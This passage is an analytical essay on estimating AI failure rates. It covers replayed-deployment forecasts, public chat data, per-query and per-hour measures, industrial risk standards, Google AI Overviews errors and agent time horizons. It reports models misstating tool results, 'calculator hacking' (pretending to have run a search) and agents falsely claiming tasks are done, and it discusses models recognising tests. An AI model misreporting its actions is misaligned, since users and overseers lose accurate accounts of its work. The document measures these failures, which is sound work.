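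|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

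In calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before the model's release, but they established this only in retrospect.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and errors in the tail that can be "roughly 10x larger". With the median error, the forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

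In the study's most prominent result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual collection of real prompts that had drawn bad replies before. The 13 cases come from three changes of model and include only content behaviours whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it found no failures in either the old or the new model and so could not predict a direction. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each got seven out of nine.

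A simpler baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer cannot know beforehand which behaviours those will be.

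To find where the errors came from, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates. Many of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

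The self-harm row gives only an unreliable estimate of the missing failure-on-demand figure. If 50 messages in 100,000 show suicidal signs and 3.7 replies in 100,000 give unsafe help, the safeguard fails on about 7.4% of demands. That is close to the 9% from the hard tests, but the two rates used to calculate it come from different models, groups of users and definitions. Also, if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, two of the 3.7 cases would be false alarms. A sound estimate would take both counts from one sample, by finding the messages that show suicidal signs and then grading the replies to them.

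Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a traditional evaluation will underestimate its failure rate.

The method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. The study's threshold was about one in 35,000 for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, assuming the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The invented chatbot's lethal doses, at one in a billion, are 5,000 times rarer than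 the lowest measurable rate, though researchers can try to forecast such failures from the worst queries in a sample.

Agents are also harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. The team had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then compared each real session with its simulated version and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses. Realistic sessions remove one obvious source of error in the failure rate, but they don't guarantee that the rate is accurate.

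### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

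In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours, and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so forecasts this accurate can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are much too imprecise to check a rate against a limit. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could be as high as one in 900 or as low as one in 110,000.

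Errors for six behaviours closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, averaged about 37 times those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference, since many forecasts fell within a factor of 11. Still, the weakness is easy to explain, because WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

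Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader modestly raised the average error for misaligned behaviour, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. More recent conversations would probably help external auditors more than access to the reasoning would.

### How the operational profile changes the rate

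WildChat forecasts go wrong partly because the operational profile, meaning each kind of task's share of use, has changed since 2023. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for the profile with a method called HIP-LLM, which estimates a success rate for each kind of task and averages these rates, weighted by share of use.

Their clearest example is the source of the GPT-4o scores that Zhao cites, which are 90.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and 55.2% on RACE-H (multiple-choice questions from high-school exams). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests. The table compares the two models' failure rates on three mixtures of the tests' questions, calculated directly from these scores.

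| Share of questions like RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

A user who asks mostly BoolQ-like questions would barely notice a difference between the models, while one who asks mostly RACE-H-like questions would see GPT-4o fail nearly three times as often. A model with similar scores on every kind of task is safer to deploy when the operator does not know how people will use it.

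The weights in this example are invented. The 51.7% is just RACE-H's share of the two tests' questions. GPT-4o's low score on RACE-H is also suspicious because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same test. There may have been a problem in how the researchers ran or graded GPT-4o. The arithmetic holds either way, but the example is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

HIP-LLM also gives a range instead of a single number. It uses results on one kind of task to inform the estimate for related tasks, and repeats the calculation under different prior assumptions to measure how much the result changes. It can then estimate the chance of several successes in a row.

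Knowing how often each kind of question comes up may not be enough, because people word the same question in different ways. Zhao therefore asks for a second distribution for how often users choose each wording of a given question. Suppose the invented chatbot fails on one dosing question in 10 million when the user spells the drug's name correctly, and on one in 100,000 when the user misspells it. If a tenth of users misspell it, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million, which is about 11 times the rate that a test with only correct spellings would find.

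The profile also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions rather than from users. A per-query rate measured in one week may be out of date a month later, even if the model still has the same name.

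### What the per-query measure is good for

The main advantage of counting failures per query is that it is easy. Operators already log messages, and each reply can be graded on its own, whereas counting per task requires someone to decide where each task ends. Multiplying the per-query rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. A developer can also publish a per-query forecast before release, which others can later check much more easily than a vague promise that the model is safe.

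A shared set of queries also allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and their ranking on Petri was almost identical to their ranking on the WildChat prompts. This could mean that ordinary queries reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or only that both methods measure general quality. GPT-5.4 Thinking may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out favouritism because both judges came from OpenAI.

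The measure is much less useful when failures differ in severity. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, cutting fabricated facts by 10% would remove 32 failures per 100,000 replies. Eliminating unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcement of delusions, extremist content and sexual content involving minors would remove about 26. A developer who tracked only the total would wrongly prefer the first improvement. Separate rates for each kind of failure solve this problem, but the rare kinds require a larger sample.

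Conversation history is harder to deal with. The graders in the replay study judged only the last reply, so they might miss harms that build up gradually. A chatbot that encourages a delusion a little more with each message may never write a reply that looks alarming by itself. Picking messages at random also gives long conversations more weight. A conversation with 100 user messages is 50 times as likely to supply a given sample as one with two. The result is a fair average over messages, but it does not measure the share of conversations that go wrong.

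A per-query rate also doesn't show how unevenly failures are distributed among users. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At reference traffic, that is 1.8 million messages a week from 490,000 people. If ChatGPT mishandled one in 1,000 of these messages, there would be 1,800 failures a week, or one for every 390,000 users. Among the 490,000 people who sent these messages, there would be one for every 272. An operator can calculate the rate for this group only by linking messages to accounts. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers from their data before they began, to protect users' privacy.

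## What small per-query rates add up to across billions of queries

In the trial model, the expected number of failures in n queries is np, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np). The table applies both formulas to the reference traffic of about 2.57 billion queries a day, or 939 billion a year, for values of p from one in 100,000 (10^-5) to one in 100 trillion (10^-14).

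| p | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 26,000 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-6 | 2,600 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-7 | 260 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-8 | 26 | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10^-9 | 2.6 | 92% | ~100% |
| 10^-10 | 0.26 | 23% | ~100% |
| 10^-11 | 0.026 | 2.5% | 99.99% |
| 10^-12 | 0.0026 | 0.26% | 61% |
| 10^-13 | 0.00026 | 0.026% | 9.0% |
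| 10^-14 | 0.000026 | 0.0026% | 0.93% |

The chance of at least one failure in a year stays close to 100% down to a p of 10^-11, then falls quickly around p = 1/n, where the operator expects one failure. For a year of reference traffic, 1/n is about 10^-12. Keeping the yearly chance below 1% requires a p of about 10^-14. In general, an operator who will accept only a small chance q of any failure in n queries needs a p of about q/n. A chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic could meet the same 1% target with a p of 10^-11. If ChatGPT's traffic has grown to 31 billion messages a week, the last figure in the table rises from 0.93% to 1.6%.

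Shared causes or uncertainty about p can change both columns of probabilities greatly.

Testing each prompt only a few times can miss failures that add up in deployment. If a prompt draws a harmful reply one time in 100, a test that collects three replies will miss the problem 97% of the time. If users send that prompt 10,000 times a day, they will get about 100 harmful replies a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) therefore sends the same prompts many times and treats each reply as an independent trial, which is meant only as a practical approximation. With this repeated testing, models with similar scores on ordinary, shallow tests had substantially different failure rates.

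Like the rates from OpenAI's hard tests, these rates do not apply to all traffic, because Broadwater's prompts come from a benchmark of safety and security risks. Gibberish also counts as a failure.

### Why the on-demand SIL band is the wrong comparison

For the chatbot, a p of 10^-5 means about 26,000 failures a day, even though that probability is at the strict end of SIL 4, the highest level in IEC 61508's table for low-demand functions.

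Comparing the chatbot with this band is a category error, because the band is for functions that get at most one demand a year. A shutdown valve with an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 10^-5 and one demand a year would lead to an average of one accident in 100,000 years. At the same rate, the chatbot's 940 billion demands a year would produce 9.4 million failures. PFDavg also measures the chance that the valve is out of action, so it doesn't cover bad answers from a working system.

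A system in constant use belongs in the standard's other column, which gives dangerous failures per hour, but the analyst has to decide whether to count failures for one user or for the whole service. The average user sends one message every six and a half hours, so at p = 10^-9 that user encounters 1.5 × 10^-10 failures an hour, which is below even the strictest limit in the table. The service as a whole has 0.107 failures an hour, about 10,000 times the loosest limit. IEC 61508 rates a function in a single installation, such as the guard on one press. A manufacturer with a million presses in use will see a million times as many failures as the owner of one, and the SIL does not limit that total.

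### Risk to one user and harm in total

Over a year, at a per-query failure rate of p = 10^-9, the average user of the hypothetical chatbot has a 1.3 in a million chance of getting a lethal-dose reply, while the operator can expect about 940 such replies across all users.

Regulators of hazardous industries have to reconcile the same two views. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield asked the country's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". HSE later extended its approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

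HSE's guideline treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual. Its upper limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. If every lethal-dose reply killed someone, the average user's yearly risk would be only slightly above one in a million. But a risk of one in a million for each of 700 million users means 700 deaths a year, so a limit on individual risk does not cap total deaths.

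HSE accepts that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not tolerate. Averages can also hide an unfair risk to a particular group. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 38 people a year in Great Britain, or one in 1.5 million. That is below the one-in-a-million line, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young.

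For this reason, HSE often calculates individual risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. For the invented chatbot, this person could be a chronically ill user who asks one dosing question a day. If the chatbot fails on one in a million dosing questions, this user's risk of getting a failure in a year is about 1 in 2,700. If every failure were fatal, that would be well above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000.

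HSE reserves the term "societal risk" for accidents that kill many people at once. The operator's 940 failures are separate events, so they would not count, however large the total. For a major industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If a single chatbot reply could lead to such an accident, the same limit would require a p below about 2 × 10^-16, nearly 50 times lower than in the last row of the table. This is only a rough guide to scale, because HSE based the limit on the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not suit very different risks.

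### "At least one" or the expected count

The chance of at least one failure is the right measure when a single failure would be catastrophic. For example, whether a chatbot ever gives someone working instructions for a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic matters far more than whether it does so once or three times. For such failures, the operator needs a p near the bottom of the table.

For errors that are tolerable one at a time, the expected number of failures is more useful than the chance of at least one. If an operator cuts the per-query failure rate p from 10^-5 to 10^-8, the expected number of failures in a year falls from 9.4 million to 9,400, but the chance of at least one is almost exactly 100% at both rates.

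Answering some practical questions requires the probability of exactly k failures, which the Poisson distribution gives as e^(−np)(np)^k/k!. At p = 10^-9, about 28 days a year pass without a lethal-dose reply. If the operator's staff can investigate five cases a day, more than five cases will arrive on about 17 days a year.

A count of failures is not enough when one failure can harm many people. A system with a per-query failure rate of 10^-9 whose failures each kill one person would have the same expected toll, about 940 deaths a year, as a system with a rate of 10^-12 whose failures each kill 1,000. The first would kill between about 880 and 1,000 people in most years, while the second would kill nobody in 39% of years and at least 1,000 people in each of the others.

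The second is worse if a disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. In 2001, HSE argued that it can, because people lose trust in the company, the regulator and the government. But HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and now withdrawn, preferred to measure harm by the expected number of deaths, after research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. By that measure, the two systems are equally bad.

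### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026, the New York Times estimated how many wrong answers appear in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the links on some search pages. The Star in Malaysia ran the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the Times concluded that this meant "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour".

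The multiplication is right. Five trillion searches a year is 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. Google (2025) gave the number of searches as a minimum based on internal data from January 2025, so the true figure may have been higher by the time of the test. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

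Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an overview, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from servers in Virginia in March and April 2026 and found that only 13.7% returned an overview. That share would reduce the total to 7 million wrong answers an hour. At a 9% error rate, overviews would have to appear on at least 35% to 40% of searches to produce 20 million wrong answers an hour, the least that "tens of millions" normally means.

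The 13.7% is not a reliable figure for all of Google either. Just over half of the queries were about sports, and trending queries leave out much of what people look up on an ordinary day. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, so the overall share depends heavily on how many searches are questions. Questions made up less than 8% of the sample. If they made up 30% of real searches, about 26% of all searches would show an overview, and wrong answers would total about 13 million an hour.

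Oumi's test measured how often AI Overviews were wrong when they appeared, but not how often an ordinary user would see one. In the company's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) explains that when a search returned no overview, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary.

### Whether the 9% applies to real searches

Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people actually search for. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* quotes a fuller statement, in which Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors".

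The objection to the questions is serious because OpenAI kept a question only if it had led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make up an answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this selection raises the error rate. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid", though he also considered outside tests crucial. But real searches are not always easier. Each SimpleQA question has a single undisputed answer that does not change over time, while people also search for breaking news and ask vague questions.

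Errors in the benchmark may matter more than Webb suggests. Google prefers its own version of the benchmark, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is a small difference in accuracy, but three points is a third of a 9% error rate.

The 91% also rests on only 1,609 overviews from the second round, far fewer than 4,326, because Oumi kept only those whose citations all led to a specific passage its software could find. About 137 of these were wrong, or 8.5%. Chance alone could move that rate by about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is a small problem compared with the choice of questions. But overviews with complete, traceable citations may be more accurate than the rest. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, and people checked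 only a small sample of its judgements. GPT-5 also judged only the answer to the question, so an overview with a correct answer and a false statement beside it counted as correct.

The table gives a range of totals, in millions of wrong answers an hour, because the share of searches with an overview and the error rate on real searches are both uncertain. The 9% error rate comes from Oumi's test, and the lower rates are assumptions.

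| Searches that show an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the newspaper's calculation) | 51 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 26 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues' sample) | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The highest estimate is about 66 times the lowest, but even the lowest comes to 19 million wrong answers a day. The probability of at least one wrong answer would be useless here, because it is practically 100% for every hour in every cell.

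The total also depends on whether the analyst counts answers or claims. Xu and colleagues split the overviews in their sample into about 98,000 factual claims, or 13 per overview, and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. If 13.7% of searches show an overview, that is about 27 million contradicted claims an hour. "Tens of millions" would then be about right for claims but too high for answers. Some of the contradictions were not real errors, because weather pages had changed before the researchers' software read them. The count also excludes false claims that agree with the cited pages.

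Converting a rate per claim into a rate per overview depends on how the unsupported claims are distributed among overviews. If each overview had 13 claims and each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, only 22% of overviews would be fully supported. The actual figure was 41.9%. Part of the difference arises because some overviews are much shorter than others, and unsupported claims also cluster by subject. In the climate category, which consists mostly of weather searches, fewer than half of the claims matched their sources, compared with 95% in health.

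The Star also reports that sources did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. But in Webb's account, those percentages are shares of all overviews, right or wrong, for the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

An average user can expect to see wrong overviews regularly, whereas lethal-dose replies are a concern mainly for the operator. With a 9% error rate and overviews on 13.7% of searches, there would be about 62 billion wrong answers a year. Google says more than two billion people see overviews each month, so the average would be about 31 wrong answers per person per year, or one every couple of weeks.

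The harm from these errors depends partly on what people would have read otherwise. The Decoder notes that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have given users better answers. If the ordinary links would have misled people on 5% of the same searches, a 9% error rate would add four percentage points, or about 3 million wrong answers an hour instead of 7 million. Few readers are likely to catch a mistake by opening the sources. Chandler cites Pew Research Center findings that people who saw an overview clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time.

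## Failure rate per hour for autonomous agents

A per-query rate suits a chatbot because each message is a separate chance to fail. An agent may get one instruction on Monday and work until Thursday, taking thousands of actions that a per-query rate would count as a single query.

### Why an agent resembles a system in continuous use

For systems that continuously control a process, Xingyu Zhao suggests a failure rate per hour, mile or transaction. IEC 61508 likewise uses PFH, its measure of dangerous failures per hour. A long-running agent is more like a railway signal, which every train depends on, than a shutdown valve that sits idle for years until a pressure surge.

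Much of what an agent has to handle results from its own earlier actions, whereas a chatbot's next question comes from the user. If an agent renames a database column, for example, it then has to deal with every program that relied on the old name. An analyst therefore cannot simply draw the demands on an agent from a fixed operational profile.

Errors also persist. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out that a persistent agent's behaviour depends on stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and on changes it has already made in the outside world. An agent that writes a wrong account number into its notes may use it for every payment until somebody corrects it. A chatbot without memory doesn't carry mistakes from one conversation to the next.

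An agent's errors can also take effect immediately. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a bank account makes the payment itself. If a person has to approve each payment, that person is a safety function that operates on demand, and the calculation is the same as for the valve. Suppose the agent attempts a wrong payment once in 1,000 hours and the reviewer misses one in 20. A wrong payment goes out about once in 20,000 hours, or 5 × 10^-5 per hour.

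An agent only partly resembles a signal, because a signal does the same job all day, while an agent may wait for an hour and then edit 50 files in a minute. The agent's hazard rate can differ greatly between those two periods, even if the average over a month is steady.

### Running time, human time, actions and tokens

An analyst has to choose a unit of time or activity for a failure rate. Pan and colleagues suggest hours spent on tasks or the number of tool calls, which are an agent's uses of outside programs such as a browser. Tokens are another possibility. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses steps. Its agents can make a "claim", which ends their part in a trial of up to 20 steps. The paper estimates a hazard rate per step, which is the probability that an agent makes its first claim at that step, given that it has made none before.

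The choice matters most when agents differ in speed. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions and uses 1.2 million tokens to do a job that would take a person ten hours, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data. The table compares two agents that take the same actions at different speeds.

| Clock | Slow agent (5 hours) | Fast agent (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 1 × 10^-6 | 1 × 10^-6 |
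| Per million tokens | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Per hour of human work replaced | 6 × 10^-5 | 6 × 10^-5 |
| Per hour of running | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-3 |
| Per job | 6 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-4 |

The fast agent fails ten times as often per hour, but it is no more likely to destroy data in any one job. An operator with a fixed amount of work therefore has no reason to prefer either agent based on the risk of data loss. An operator who keeps both running around the clock will get ten times as much work and ten times as many failures from the fast one. Anyone supervising the fast agent also has a tenth of the time to intervene.

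Measuring an agent's work in actions, tokens or human time distorts the failure rate in other ways. Reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action. Token counts rise when a model reasons longer, even if it then does the same thing. Human time, meaning how long a person would take to do the task, allows comparison with people, but someone has to measure or estimate it, and a task that is quick for a person can be hard for an agent.

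Here, an agent-hour means one agent running for one hour of clock time, so ten agents running for an hour make ten agent-hours. The best-known measurements of agents use human time instead.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

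An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time, or take longer and fail. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against misreading the horizon as the length of time the agent can run.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success declines with task length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, given no failure so far. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

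success = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. This is the constant-rate formula e^(−λt) with λ = 0.693/T50. T50 acts as a half-life, like that of a radioactive element.

Ord's rationale is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the agent has to get through all of them. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the formula gives these limits:

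| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1 minute |

Each extra nine of reliability makes the longest task an agent can do about ten times shorter. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon has to double about six times before the agent can do with 99% reliability what it now does half the time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, six doublings would take about three and a half years. They also saw signs of faster growth since 2024, which would reduce that time.

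The early evidence fitted a constant failure rate reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is within the noise. Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer. People's success rate, however, fell more slowly than the formula predicts. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put it at about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

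### Testing the half-life on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, does not fit a constant failure rate well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original suite of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon 0.322 × 289 minutes, or 93 minutes. It would also give 94% success on 27-minute tasks rather than 80%, so the agent failed about three times as often as predicted.

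The Weibull curve allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The curve passes through 80% at 27 minutes when (27/289)^k = 0.322, which gives k = 0.48.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord himself gave up the constant rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which every model had a k below 1. Most agents had a k of around 0.6, while people had a k of 0.37. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human value because of the wide gap between its two horizons, and was puzzled that its estimate was about the same as for other agents.

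The puzzle may come partly from limited data. METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so the 27 minutes is not a separate measurement, and the 0.48 mainly describes the shape of that curve. Also, only 14 of the original suite's 170 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length.

The curves differ most at task lengths with little data. METR usually uses the log-logistic curve, in which the odds of success vary as a power of task length. The table extends three curves to very short and very long tasks. All three give Opus 4.5 a 50% chance of success at 4 hours 49 minutes, but only the last two also match its 80% horizon.

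| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4.2 minutes | 3% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 2.5 seconds | 22% |
| Log-logistic | 6.7 seconds | 28% |

None of these extreme values was measured. When Ord fitted both models to the full data, the 99% horizon from the Weibull was a twentieth as long as that from the log-logistic, and he concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". An operator who needs 99% reliability should therefore test the agent directly on the short tasks it will be given.

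### Easy tasks, hard tasks and errors that breed errors

A k below 1 can arise even when no task becomes safer over time, so it does not by itself show that agents become safer the longer they work.

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard rate, and that at every task length 40% of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The average success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches Opus 4.5. The hazard rate across all tasks appears to fall from 0.58 to 0.04 per hour of human work, but only because the agent has failed on nearly all the hard tasks by then. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

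Repeated runs show whether tasks of the same length differ in how often an agent solves them. One measure of consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at one task. Of two agents with the same 50% success rate overall, one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. METR's data are closer to the first pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

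Ruiqi Zhao (2026), a different researcher from Xingyu Zhao, proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot determine how the hazard rate changes within a task. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is compatible with both a constant and a rising hazard rate within each task. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of about a tenth.

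Ruiqi Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs with longer tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at an equally hard two-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours.

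A related comparison with four runs suggests a rising failure rate. If the rate were constant, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría, cited by Ruiqi Zhao, found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average.

Ruiqi Zhao's own estimates support the same conclusion, but not consistently. They rule out a constant or falling average rate for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data. In the newer data, they rule this out for nine of ten models in the main analysis, but for none of the ten when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, excluding those with times METR estimated.

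The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. As tasks get longer, their difficulty for agents may grow faster than the time people need to complete them. The estimates also depend on repeated runs being independent and on long tasks having the same mix of difficulty as short ones. They cast doubt on the idea that agents become safer as they work, but they don't establish that agents become less safe.

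More direct evidence comes from experiments that score each step of a run. Ruiqi Zhao cites several, including *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by Sinha, Arun and colleagues. The researchers gave language models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy per step still fell as runs got longer, and the models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

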